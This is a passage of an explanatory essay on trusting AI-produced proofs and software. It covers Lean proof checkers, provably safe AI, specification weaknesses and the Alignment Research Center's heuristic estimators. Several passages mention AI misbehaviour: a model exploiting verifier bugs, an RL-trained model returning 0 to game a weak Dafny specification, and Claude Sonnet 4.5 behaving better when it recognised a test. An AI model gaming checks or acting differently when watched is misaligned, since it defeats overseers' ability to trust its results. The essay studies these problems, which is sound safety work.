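Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that extra checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case where a separate checker caught a false proof that had passed the main kernel, and he compares storing whole proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car that also breaks down. He would prefer a smaller kernel whose basic rules are the only way to create theorems. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and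 that nanoda caught all of them. This is the kind of evidence Paulson had asked for, though nobody had used those mistakes in a published proof. A smaller kernel would still be easier to get right, and Lean's developers are working on simpler ones.

An AI system rewarded for every proof Lean accepts has an incentive to look for bugs in Lean. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen one try to exploit a bug without being asked. But Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attacks. This seems sensible, because people can't rely on noticing something odd in a 17-million-line proof.

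### A checker with its own correctness proof

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Breitner's search for a better solution. He first asked Claude to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. Nobody would then have needed to trust the checker as a whole, but the extra work made it too slow.

He then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a proof that covers everything it could accept. The proof translates Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each object that con-leche accepts becomes a member of the set for its type. A false statement becomes the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of one, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

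The correctness proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel also checked the correctness proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have hidden a mistake in it. For a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis to get through in this way, con-leche would need a flaw, its correctness proof would need an error that the kernel missed, and Alpöge's proof would have to exploit the flaw. Nanoda, which Claude did not write, would also have to accept Alpöge's proof.

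*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) points out another weakness. The proof is about con-leche's code, but the computer runs a compiled translation of it, and the compiler could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, which has its own compiler. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same method. For compiler bugs to get a false proof past both checkers, both compilers would need bugs that let through that same proof. Lean began including both checkers in October 2026, about a month before the Riemann proof.

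### What people still have to understand

On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a much shorter version of the Riemann proof. He wrote it with colleagues and Claude. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the new version has about 76,000 lines and compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary machine, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented one. Rubinstein ran Lean's strictest check on the new version, and all six checkers accepted it.

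The shorter version made the proof much easier to check, but it hardly changed what a person has to read. According to its instructions, anyone who wants to trust the result should read the statements and the list of axioms, about two dozen lines in all, and then run the checks. The statements are the same as in the original, but they depend on Mathlib's definitions, and the two versions use different releases of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions agreed but had not formally checked that everything beneath them did.

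Besides those lines, people who rely on the result have to trust the logic that the checkers implement, the programs that exported the proof and compared the statements, and the compilers and hardware they all ran on. But they don't need to trust any single checker, because several accepted the proof and only one has to be right. They don't need to know anything about Claude either, since its record in mathematics and its reasons for choosing a particular step don't affect whether the proof is valid.

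This strongly supports the second premise of the argument that understanding is temporary, which is that other methods can supply correctness and warranted trust. The premise has to hold for things too complex to understand, and a proof whose own author can't follow large parts of it is a clear example. But the example supports the premise only for correctness, since many mathematicians also want a proof to explain why a theorem is true.

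Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis have neither read the statement nor run a checker. They rely on the number theorists who read the statement and on the volunteers who ran the checks. This works as long as enough people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to notice a missing condition such as *s* ≠ 1.

How much those people have to understand depends on the theorem's definitions and hardly at all on the length of its proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the amount was manageable because mathematicians had spent years building and checking Mathlib's version of the zeta function. For the classification of finite simple groups, they have to understand about 5,600 lines that an AI system wrote. As AI systems prove theorems about newer and more complicated objects, they will probably write more of the definitions too, and someone will have to read those definitions to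 know what the proofs have proved.

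## Verified software and the problem of stating what is wanted

People can also prove theorems about software, because a program is a mathematical object. Engineers call this formal verification. For example, they might prove that a program never reads memory it isn't permitted to access, whatever input it receives. If this worked for powerful AI systems, people could rely on them without understanding them, just as mathematicians rely on a computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem that nobody has checked entirely by hand.

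Mathematicians agree on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, even though no one has proved it. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do, so someone has to write one, and a proof guarantees only what that statement covers.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to make proof the main way of controlling AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose these steps:

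1. An AI system learns how to do a task.
2. People write a specification, with help from AI.
3. AI writes the method out as ordinary code and proves that the code meets the specification.
4. Hardware checks the proof and refuses to run code that lacks a valid one.

In 1998, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which is code that comes with its own proof. The recipient sets a rule, and a checker on their machine tests whether the proof shows that the code obeys it. As with a mathematical proof, the recipient doesn't have to trust the author. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this idea to authors much more intelligent than people. They would apply it first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run AI.

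Under this plan, nobody has to read the code or the proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) accepts that both will be too long to read. A person would only have to write the specification and trust the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

The finished systems would mostly not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. A model could write the code, or a second AI system could extract the method from the model's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that a model may need roughly human-level intelligence to write out everything it knows, which could be too late. Extraction depends on interpretability research, which has not come close to translating a large model into code. But people would not have to understand the code, so the limits on human-readable explanations matter less here.

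A bigger difficulty is that many tasks have no specification. Tegmark and Omohundro mention translation as something neural networks do better than any program people know how to write. Nobody can state formally what makes a translation good. Someone could prove that a translation program never sends a document to a third party, but not that it translates well.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can guarantee safety. They reason that if no proof of a computer's safety property exists, there must be some way to violate that property, and a powerful AI system may find it. This holds for a computer as described mathematically, but a real machine may not match its description. A system may also be safe even if nobody has proved it.

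### How much AI can already verify

Verification has been too expensive for most software. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) mention in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* that verifying the system that controls access in Amazon's cloud service took four years of expert labour.

AI is making verified software much easier to produce. Tegmark calls it "vericoding" when a person writes a formal specification and AI writes both the code and the proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary language models on 12,504 specifications. They succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. On the easier task of proving that existing Dafny code meets its specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

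The highest of these rates was in Dafny, which has a larger trusted base. It relies on an automatic solver called Z3 for most of the proving, and Z3 is far longer than 300 lines. The models did worst in Lean, where they have to produce a proof that a small kernel can check.

Results improved quickly in 2026. CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems in Lean. For each one, the AI system must turn an English description into a specification, prove it equivalent to a human-written one, then write a program and prove it correct. In the original tests, the best systems completed all the steps for one problem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) completed up to 59. They also found that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all 80 findings. On problems with sound premises, the best system succeeded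 96.2% of the time.

Programs that manage their own memory are harder to verify. Fan and colleagues tested 303 functions in the language C, and the models produced a verified version 31.4% of the time. In one example, 16 lines of code needed 34 lines of annotations to guide the verifier. The models mostly preserved what the functions were supposed to do, and 94% of their errors came from gaps in their knowledge of the verifier's rules. That looks like a problem more training could fix, and the best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is well behind current models.

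### What replaced line-by-line reading at Bun

Most AI-written software still has no proof of correctness, even when there is far too much of it to read. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, used Claude to translate this toolkit for running JavaScript programs from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun by then and whose Claude Code depends on it.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. The change added more than a million lines. Claude Code began using the new version in June, and Willison (2026) found traces of it in a copy of the program. Bun (2026) announced the full release on 20 August.

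Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun had about 60,000 on Linux, which together made 1.4 million checks. They were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but not all of it.

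Rust's compiler also helped by rejecting several common kinds of memory error, except in blocks that programmers mark as unsafe, which hold about 4% of Bun's Rust code. This resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's plan on a small scale. The compiler enforces a rule for every possible input, and people need to know the rule but not how each part of the program obeys it.

Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust these tests to catch mistakes in a million "unreviewed" lines when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. "Unreviewed" is an exaggeration, but the objection is good. The new program was supposed to behave like the old one, so the old one served as the specification, but the tests compared their behavior only in situations someone had thought to test.

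Sumner reports 19 known cases where the new version broke something, all since fixed. In one, a line of code updated a list as part of a debugging check. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users get, so the list stopped updating. The Zig and Rust lines looked almost identical, so a person comparing them could easily have missed the difference.

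### Programs that meet the wrong specification

A new program has no old version to copy, so someone has to write down what it should do. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts numbers and writes this specification:

For all positions *i* < *j* in the output, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. An empty list has no elements to be out of order, so a proof checker would be right to accept a proof that the program meets the specification.

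The specification also has to require that the output contain each value exactly as many times as the input does, which leaves only the correct answer. If it required only that the output have the same length as the input, the program could return [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 3]. If it also required the same distinct values, the program could still return [1, 1, 3].

Writing the specification is still worthwhile. The finished specification for sorting is two lines long, and it applies to the most complicated sorting program as well as to the simplest. The person who writes it has to understand what sorting is, but not how the program sorts.

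It may not be what everyone wants, though. A hospital that sorts patients by urgency may expect equally urgent patients to stay in order of arrival, and this specification doesn't require that. It also sets no limit on how long the program can take to finish.

*DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs can meet it and still give different outputs for the same valid input. By this definition, the corrected sorting specification is strong when sorting numbers but weak when sorting patients. The definition is useful because a computer can search for such pairs without information about what anyone wanted. For the same reason, the search can't detect a strong specification that is wrong, such as one that requires numbers in descending order when ascending order was wanted.

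Weak specifications also occur in serious software. *DafnyCert* cites earlier work that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems. In each case, an incorrect program could still pass verification.

AI-written programs can have the same problem on a larger scale. In Dafny, a programmer states what a function must return in a clause called a postcondition. Without one, Dafny checks such things as whether the program will finish, but not whether its answer is right. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 programs using other researchers' published method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a named specification.

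These figures make the programs look worse than they were. The method's example prompt had no postconditions, so the model had little reason to write any. Most of the programs were right, since 92.6% passed the standard tests, but Dafny's acceptance of them was hardly any evidence of this.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires every part of a program to have a postcondition tied to a named specification. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests, though some of these failures may have come from translating the programs into Rust or from faulty tests. A further set of checks, which included whether the specification itself rejected wrong answers, gives more direct evidence about the specifications. Of 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and the tests, only 535 also passed these checks.

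An AI system may also learn to look for weak specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model by rewarding it when Dafny accepted its programs, with partial credit for programs that only compiled. Its average reward on problems not used in training rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then looked at some of the programs and found that, in a task about packing cowbells where the specification required only that the answer not be negative, the model had learned to return 0.

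In another task, the specification contained a formula for the answer, and the model's program used it. Tan counts this as cheating, which makes sense in training, where the model was supposed to find the method itself. But if the formula is right, the program is too. For users, however, checking such a specification is as much work as checking the program. They save effort only when it is easier to say what they want than how to get it, as with sorting.

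### Specifying harm in the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that some safety requirements are easy to write formally, such as the rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They recommend starting with these before trying to specify something like "don't drive humanity extinct".

Even simple requirements can leave out what matters. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code could have been valid the whole time.

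*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

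Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety, so that nobody can use them to make a deadly virus. The specification might be that no order may produce anything that causes disease in people. To prove that an order meets this specification, the verifier needs a world model that predicts what the DNA would do inside a human body.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects its symbols to that world. Dickson argues that nobody will have a precise enough model any time soon, because biology is much too complicated. A proof about a machine is also harder to check than a proof in mathematics, Dickson adds, because someone also has to inspect the machine and confirm that it matches its description.

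Tegmark and Omohundro support this second point with an example. Researchers have shown that an attacker could add a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rarely used instruction charges the capacitor, which opens a way into the system once it is full. A proof about the software would remain valid, because it assumes that the chip works as designed.

Defenders of the framework reply that a guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and that a world model can be cautious instead of complete. Engineers design a bridge for a heavier load than they expect, without predicting every vehicle that will cross it. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise treat the gap between a physical system and its model as an error that researchers should learn to measure and limit. They also suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the keys the device needs to work.

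A cautious specification could avoid the need to model the human body. It might allow the DNA machine to make only sequences on an approved list, a rule that is easy to state and whose enforcement is easy to prove. But biologists would have to decide what goes on the list based on what they know about disease, without a proof that their decisions are right. The rule would also block harmless new sequences, including ones that researchers need for medicines.

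The reply therefore works best for narrow machines whose users can accept a strict list of permitted actions. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that writes emails, gives advice and runs errands online. An email can do harm by persuading someone, and no one has a mathematical model of this kind of harm that is reliable enough to support a proof.

### Whether AI can write the specifications

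Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI checking that they haven't forgotten anything. People may not keep that role. *AuXSpec* (2026) argues that writing formal specifications takes so much expertise that AI will have to do it if verified software is to become common. People would then need a way to tell whether a specification captures what they meant.

AI systems make some of the same mistakes as people when they write specifications. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that the numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. A specification can also be too strict and reject correct programs.

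The audit of CLEVER suggests that AI may already be better at writing specifications than the people who write benchmarks. About half of the human specifications were arguably wrong, while the three AI systems produced an arguably valid one for between 87.0% and 98.8% of the problems. However, the AI systems judged this validity themselves, and Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only the best system's work.

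For another 13 problems, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning, and the AI system and the human chose different ones. A proof cannot settle which one was intended. Sosso and colleagues also asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 problems. Claude wrote 290 specifications, but only 15 matched the human version, partly because many of the human versions were faulty.

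Programs can do some of the judging by taking an example with a known answer and testing whether the specification accepts that answer and rejects a wrong one. This catches the mistake about common factors as soon as someone tries 3 and 6, but it depends on having the right examples. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark based on real software problems, uses an audit panel to grade AI-written specifications, which must cover every legitimate input, be true of the intended behaviour and rule out every incorrect program. The second requirement is the hardest to check mechanically, because only people can say what they intended.

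People might not have to read the specifications to answer that. If an AI system writes two versions of a sorting specification, another program can look for a case where they differ, such as two equally urgent patients who arrived at different times. The hospital's staff could then say which patient should come first, without knowing any logic. This would replace some reading of specifications with questions about cases, which the people affected can often answer better than programmers can.

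But this method produces a question only when two versions disagree. If every version leaves out the same thing, no example will reveal the omission. The pneumonia model's developers could have answered any number of questions about predicting deaths without thinking of the extra care that asthmatics had received. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma would have had to point it out.

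## Formal explanations that no person needs to read

Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly replace neural networks with verified code. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, would keep the networks and accept something weaker than a proof. Its researchers want to explain a network in a formal language and give the explanation to an algorithm, which would use it to estimate how the network behaves. According to the center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. No person would have to read it, so the limits on human-readable explanations would not apply.

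The main purpose of these explanations is to estimate how often a model will do something disastrous. Suppose developers have a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not, and that a random input leads to a catastrophic output with probability *p*. They would need to run the model on about 1/*p* random inputs to see one catastrophe. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 3/*p* trials without a catastrophe to be confident that the rate is below *p*.

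Knowing how the model and the detector work could make most of those trials unnecessary. Suppose the detector flags an output only if three conditions hold. If each holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, *p* is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

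This works only if the conditions are independent. If the same inputs cause all three, *p* is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation therefore has to include every important connection between the parts of the system.

### Why a full proof asks too much

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. They then devised 102 computer-assisted methods and used them to prove minimum levels of accuracy for the models.

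The longest kind of proof runs the model on every possible input and gives its exact accuracy. If the model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The shortest is the trivial proof that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between use facts about how the model works to avoid checking every case.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds. This suggests that verification and understanding are linked. Proving something about a network without trying every input requires finding a reason why it is true, which the proof records. The evidence comes from tiny models doing one simple task, but it counts against the idea that verification could make understanding entirely unnecessary. It doesn't show whether a person has to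 have that understanding.

As the proofs got shorter, even the best ones guaranteed less. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this to proofs having to allow for every way parts of a network might interact. Suppose 1,000 parts each add an error of 0.01, either up or down. If the directions are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. But unless someone can prove that the errors don't all go the same way, a proof has to allow for a total of 10.

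It is often very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. Most people would guess that one tenth of the digits of π are zeros, because nobody knows of a reason for any digit to be more common than another, but nobody has proved it. The centre therefore considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. It proposes instead to assume that there is no pattern until someone points one out, and then to revise the estimate.

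Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at the centre, tried this on one of the models that pick the largest number. The estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the bounds that Gross and colleagues had proved. But unlike those bounds, the estimates didn't guarantee a minimum accuracy.

### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that makes a best guess at the value of a mathematical expression, given a set of arguments about it. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) write this guess as *G*(*Y* | Π), where *Y* is the expression and Π is the set of arguments. *Y* might be a neural network's average output or its rate of catastrophes. Nobody has built an estimator that works well for all kinds of expressions.

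In one of their examples, *Y* is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess is 4.5 for each digit and 20 × 4.5 = 90 for the sum. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all 20 digits, the estimate is 78, which is the correct sum.

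The estimator treats the digits as unrelated because no argument has linked them. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. They also want estimates to agree with proofs, so if Π contains a proof that *Y* lies between 70 and 80, the estimate must fall in that range. They think an estimator's errors should not be predictable from the arguments it has been given. If those arguments show that an estimate of 90 is probably too high, the estimate should be lower.

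A heuristic estimator gives weaker assurance than a proof checker. The checker rejects a proof that is missing a necessary step, but the estimator still returns a number when a heuristic argument leaves out an important fact, and that number may be badly wrong. The centre hopes to make the estimate reliable by searching very thoroughly for patterns.

### Calculating an average without samples

Many units in neural networks apply the rule max(0, *x*), which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose *x* comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit's average output is

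∫₀^∞ *x* · *e*^(−*x*²/2) / √(2π) d*x* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The integral is easy because −*e*^(−*x*²/2) has derivative *x* · *e*^(−*x*²/2) and rises from −1 at *x* = 0 towards 0 as *x* grows.

Someone could instead draw 100 values of *x* and average the outputs. The outputs have a variance of ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, so their standard deviation is about 0.584. The average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.584/√100, or about 0.06. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 341,000 samples, whereas the formula gives the exact answer.

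A network has many such units in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. An algorithm can estimate the network's average output without running it on any input. It describes the spread of values in the first layer with a few statistics, uses them and the weights to calculate the same statistics for the second layer, and repeats this through the last layer.

The hard part is choosing which statistics to keep. Suppose the first layer has two units, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and a unit in the second layer computes max(0, *a* − *b*). Since *a* − *b* always equals *x*, the right answer is again 0.399.

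An algorithm that keeps only the mean and variance of each unit gets this wrong because it treats *a* and *b* as unrelated. It adds their variances, which gives *a* − *b* a variance of 0.682 and a standard deviation of 0.826. For a normal distribution with mean 0, the average after the max step is 0.399 times the standard deviation, so the estimate is 0.329.

In fact *a* and *b* are related, because they are never both positive. Their average product is therefore 0, and their covariance is 0 − 0.399², or about −0.159. The variance of *a* − *b* is then 0.682 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, and the estimate is exact. In the terminology of heuristic estimators, the covariance is an argument that describes how *a* and *b* are related.

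Covariances aren't always enough. Another unit might compute max(0, *a* + *b*), where *a* + *b* is the absolute value of *x*. The correct average is 0.798, but a normal curve with the right mean and variance gives an estimate of 0.824, because about 9% of its area is below zero and *a* + *b* is never negative. To do better, an algorithm needs statistics that describe how the distribution differs from a normal curve.

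Cumulants are a family of statistics that do this. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. An algorithm that keeps more orders is usually more accurate but takes longer to run.

### What the 2026 results cover

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied this method to multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. They used random weights and did not train the networks. They compared their estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples, which they treated as the truth.

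For networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), their best methods had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the methods began to do worse than sampling when they kept cumulants up to the fourth order.

They also proved that their method takes fewer steps than sampling when the network is wide enough. One run of a network *n* units wide takes about *n*² steps, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², or about *n*²/ε² steps in total. Their method takes about *n*/ε² steps. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently small ε, and units that apply a polynomial instead of max(0, *x*). Wu and colleagues think they could extend it to other units with more work.

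The results for rare events bear most directly on safety. Wu and colleagues changed the end of the network to test whether a value exceeded 3, and estimated how often this happened. Their method used about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was less than 30% of the true probability. Someone who drew 5,695 samples would see no such event about 99% of the time.

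Developers might use such estimates in training as well as in testing. Ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid a dangerous event that never comes up in the samples. With a calculated estimate of the event's probability, developers could adjust the weights to reduce that probability before the event ever happens. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues used such estimates to train a network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

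Depth is still a problem for the centre's methods. In 2026 the centre and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to find better methods for random networks, and entrants could use sampling. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closed to entries in October, the organisers used wider and shallower networks to give methods like the centre's a better chance.

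All these networks are random, whereas the networks people use are trained. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, which deals with the simplest case. The next step would be to follow a network through training, which Hilton expects to be much harder. The centre has similar methods for several problems outside neural networks, but *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) notes that those problems have no learned parameters either.

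### The Matching Sampling Principle

The centre believes something like this is possible for every network. Its Matching Sampling Principle is the conjecture that an algorithm given a suitable explanation can estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling, with the same amount of computing.

More precisely, take any network design and suppose that the network receives a context *c* and an input *x*. The conjecture is that there is an estimator for that design which meets three conditions. For every setting of the network's weights there must be an explanation, at most about as long as the list of weights, with which the estimator does the following at any error level ε:

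- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it never assumes that unseen cases resemble tested ones.

Averaging 1/ε² random samples already meets the conditions on time and error, so only the requirement to be mechanistic makes the conjecture difficult. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply contain the answer. The contexts prevent this because there are usually far too many for the explanation to contain an answer for each.

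*Competing with sampling* gives an example in which requiring an estimator to be mechanistic seems perverse. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and the explanation suggests an average output of 0 with no further detail. Someone runs 100 of the inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it includes the 100 known outputs but still uses 0 for the others. If the network always outputs 1, the estimate stays badly wrong until someone adds the reason to the explanation.

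This strictness is meant to handle models that behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Such behaviour can't skew an estimator that doesn't count good behaviour as evidence.

The centre expects a method that matches sampling in the worst case to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure that an explanation can use. It argues that any large departure from what chance would produce must have a reason, and that an explanation can describe it. The argument is plausible, but the conjecture is very strong. Wu and colleagues note that it implies someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

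An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. In another version of the conjecture, a second program monitors the training and builds the explanation as the network learns, in roughly the time the training takes. If it took exactly as long, developers would pay about twice as much for each model. The centre calls this a small price for avoiding catastrophe, but a company might disagree if its competitors were not paying it too.

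### How to tell when an explanation is complete

If no person reads an explanation, something other than a reader's judgement has to show whether it leaves anything out. The centre proposes surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss.

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

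In the centre's example, a circuit of logic gates has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, so the total is 256 bits.

Now suppose someone notices that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate. The remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, which brings the total down to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them must be TRUE. Establishing this requires checking 23 facts about the gates, each with two possibilities, which takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

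Researchers can decide whether to keep looking for a better explanation by comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, also in bits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better one. The best explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts may be a table of those facts. Surprise accounting doesn't involve a person, unlike the usual measures of human understanding.

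The Alignment Research Center has tried these ideas on tiny trained networks. The smallest one that its *AlgZoo* analyses has 10 parameters and identifies the smaller of two numbers. Researchers calculated from the signs and sizes of the parameters that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 times, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision. The total surprise was about 40 bits, which they think plausibly matches the amount of selection during training.

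The largest network the researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out that several of its 16 units track the largest number so far, leaving out particular positions. The connections of most other units are harder to untangle, and the researchers could not use what they had learned to estimate the network's accuracy well. They would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling at estimating accuracy for most of the larger models in the collection, none of which has more than 1,408 parameters.

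People did this analysis by hand, so it does not test whether an algorithm could do the explaining. The centre describes it as a warm-up. But it shows how much harder it is to find a complete explanation than a useful insight. Knowing that some units track the largest number would satisfy many people who asked how the network works, but it was not enough to predict how often the network is right.

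### The obstacles

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined several difficulties in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts about finding explanations, estimating low probabilities and detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. ARC drew attention to the series on its own blog. The nearest thing to a reply is *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote in 2026 as a personal view. Winer points out that the series appeared before much of the current programme took shape. Progress since then has mostly been in estimating quantities for random networks, and Winer acknowledges that much is missing elsewhere.

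The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer offers rules of thumb, such as never assuming that a model's average error is low because it was low on 100 random inputs. Researchers can use these rules to judge particular algorithms, but without a definition nobody can prove or refute the Matching Sampling Principle in general. Some natural requirements may also take too much computation to meet. For one problem about averages of products, Christiano and colleagues found that calculating a simple kind of estimator with a natural accuracy property is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle.

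Trained networks are the larger difficulty. Keeping only the low-order cumulants works for random weights because the higher ones are usually small, but training can make them large. In 2025 the centre reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. But Winer writes that the centre does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about learned structure, and that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

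A network's weights might also hide how it works. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except how it responds to inputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, studying its finished weights would not explain how it works. The centre proposes watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms. A regulator or customer who received only the finished weights could not do this and would have to rely on whoever trained the network.

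They would also have to trust the explanation. Unlike proof checkers, the centre's estimators aren't required to verify the explanations they receive, partly because some true explanations have no short proof. For example, a training program might try a huge number of random networks and keep one with an unusually high average output. A monitoring program could record how the network was selected, but the estimator would have to accept the record without checking it. The trusted base would therefore include the monitoring program, which is likely to be far more complicated than the kernel of a proof checker.

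Even a perfect estimator needs a description of the inputs the model will receive, and nobody can calculate from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. Winer accepts ordinary sampling for this, arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool people but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. This is reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers, who look for inputs that make a model misbehave. The plan in *Competing with sampling* tries to account for attackers by training the model against inputs chosen to make catastrophes as likely as possible.

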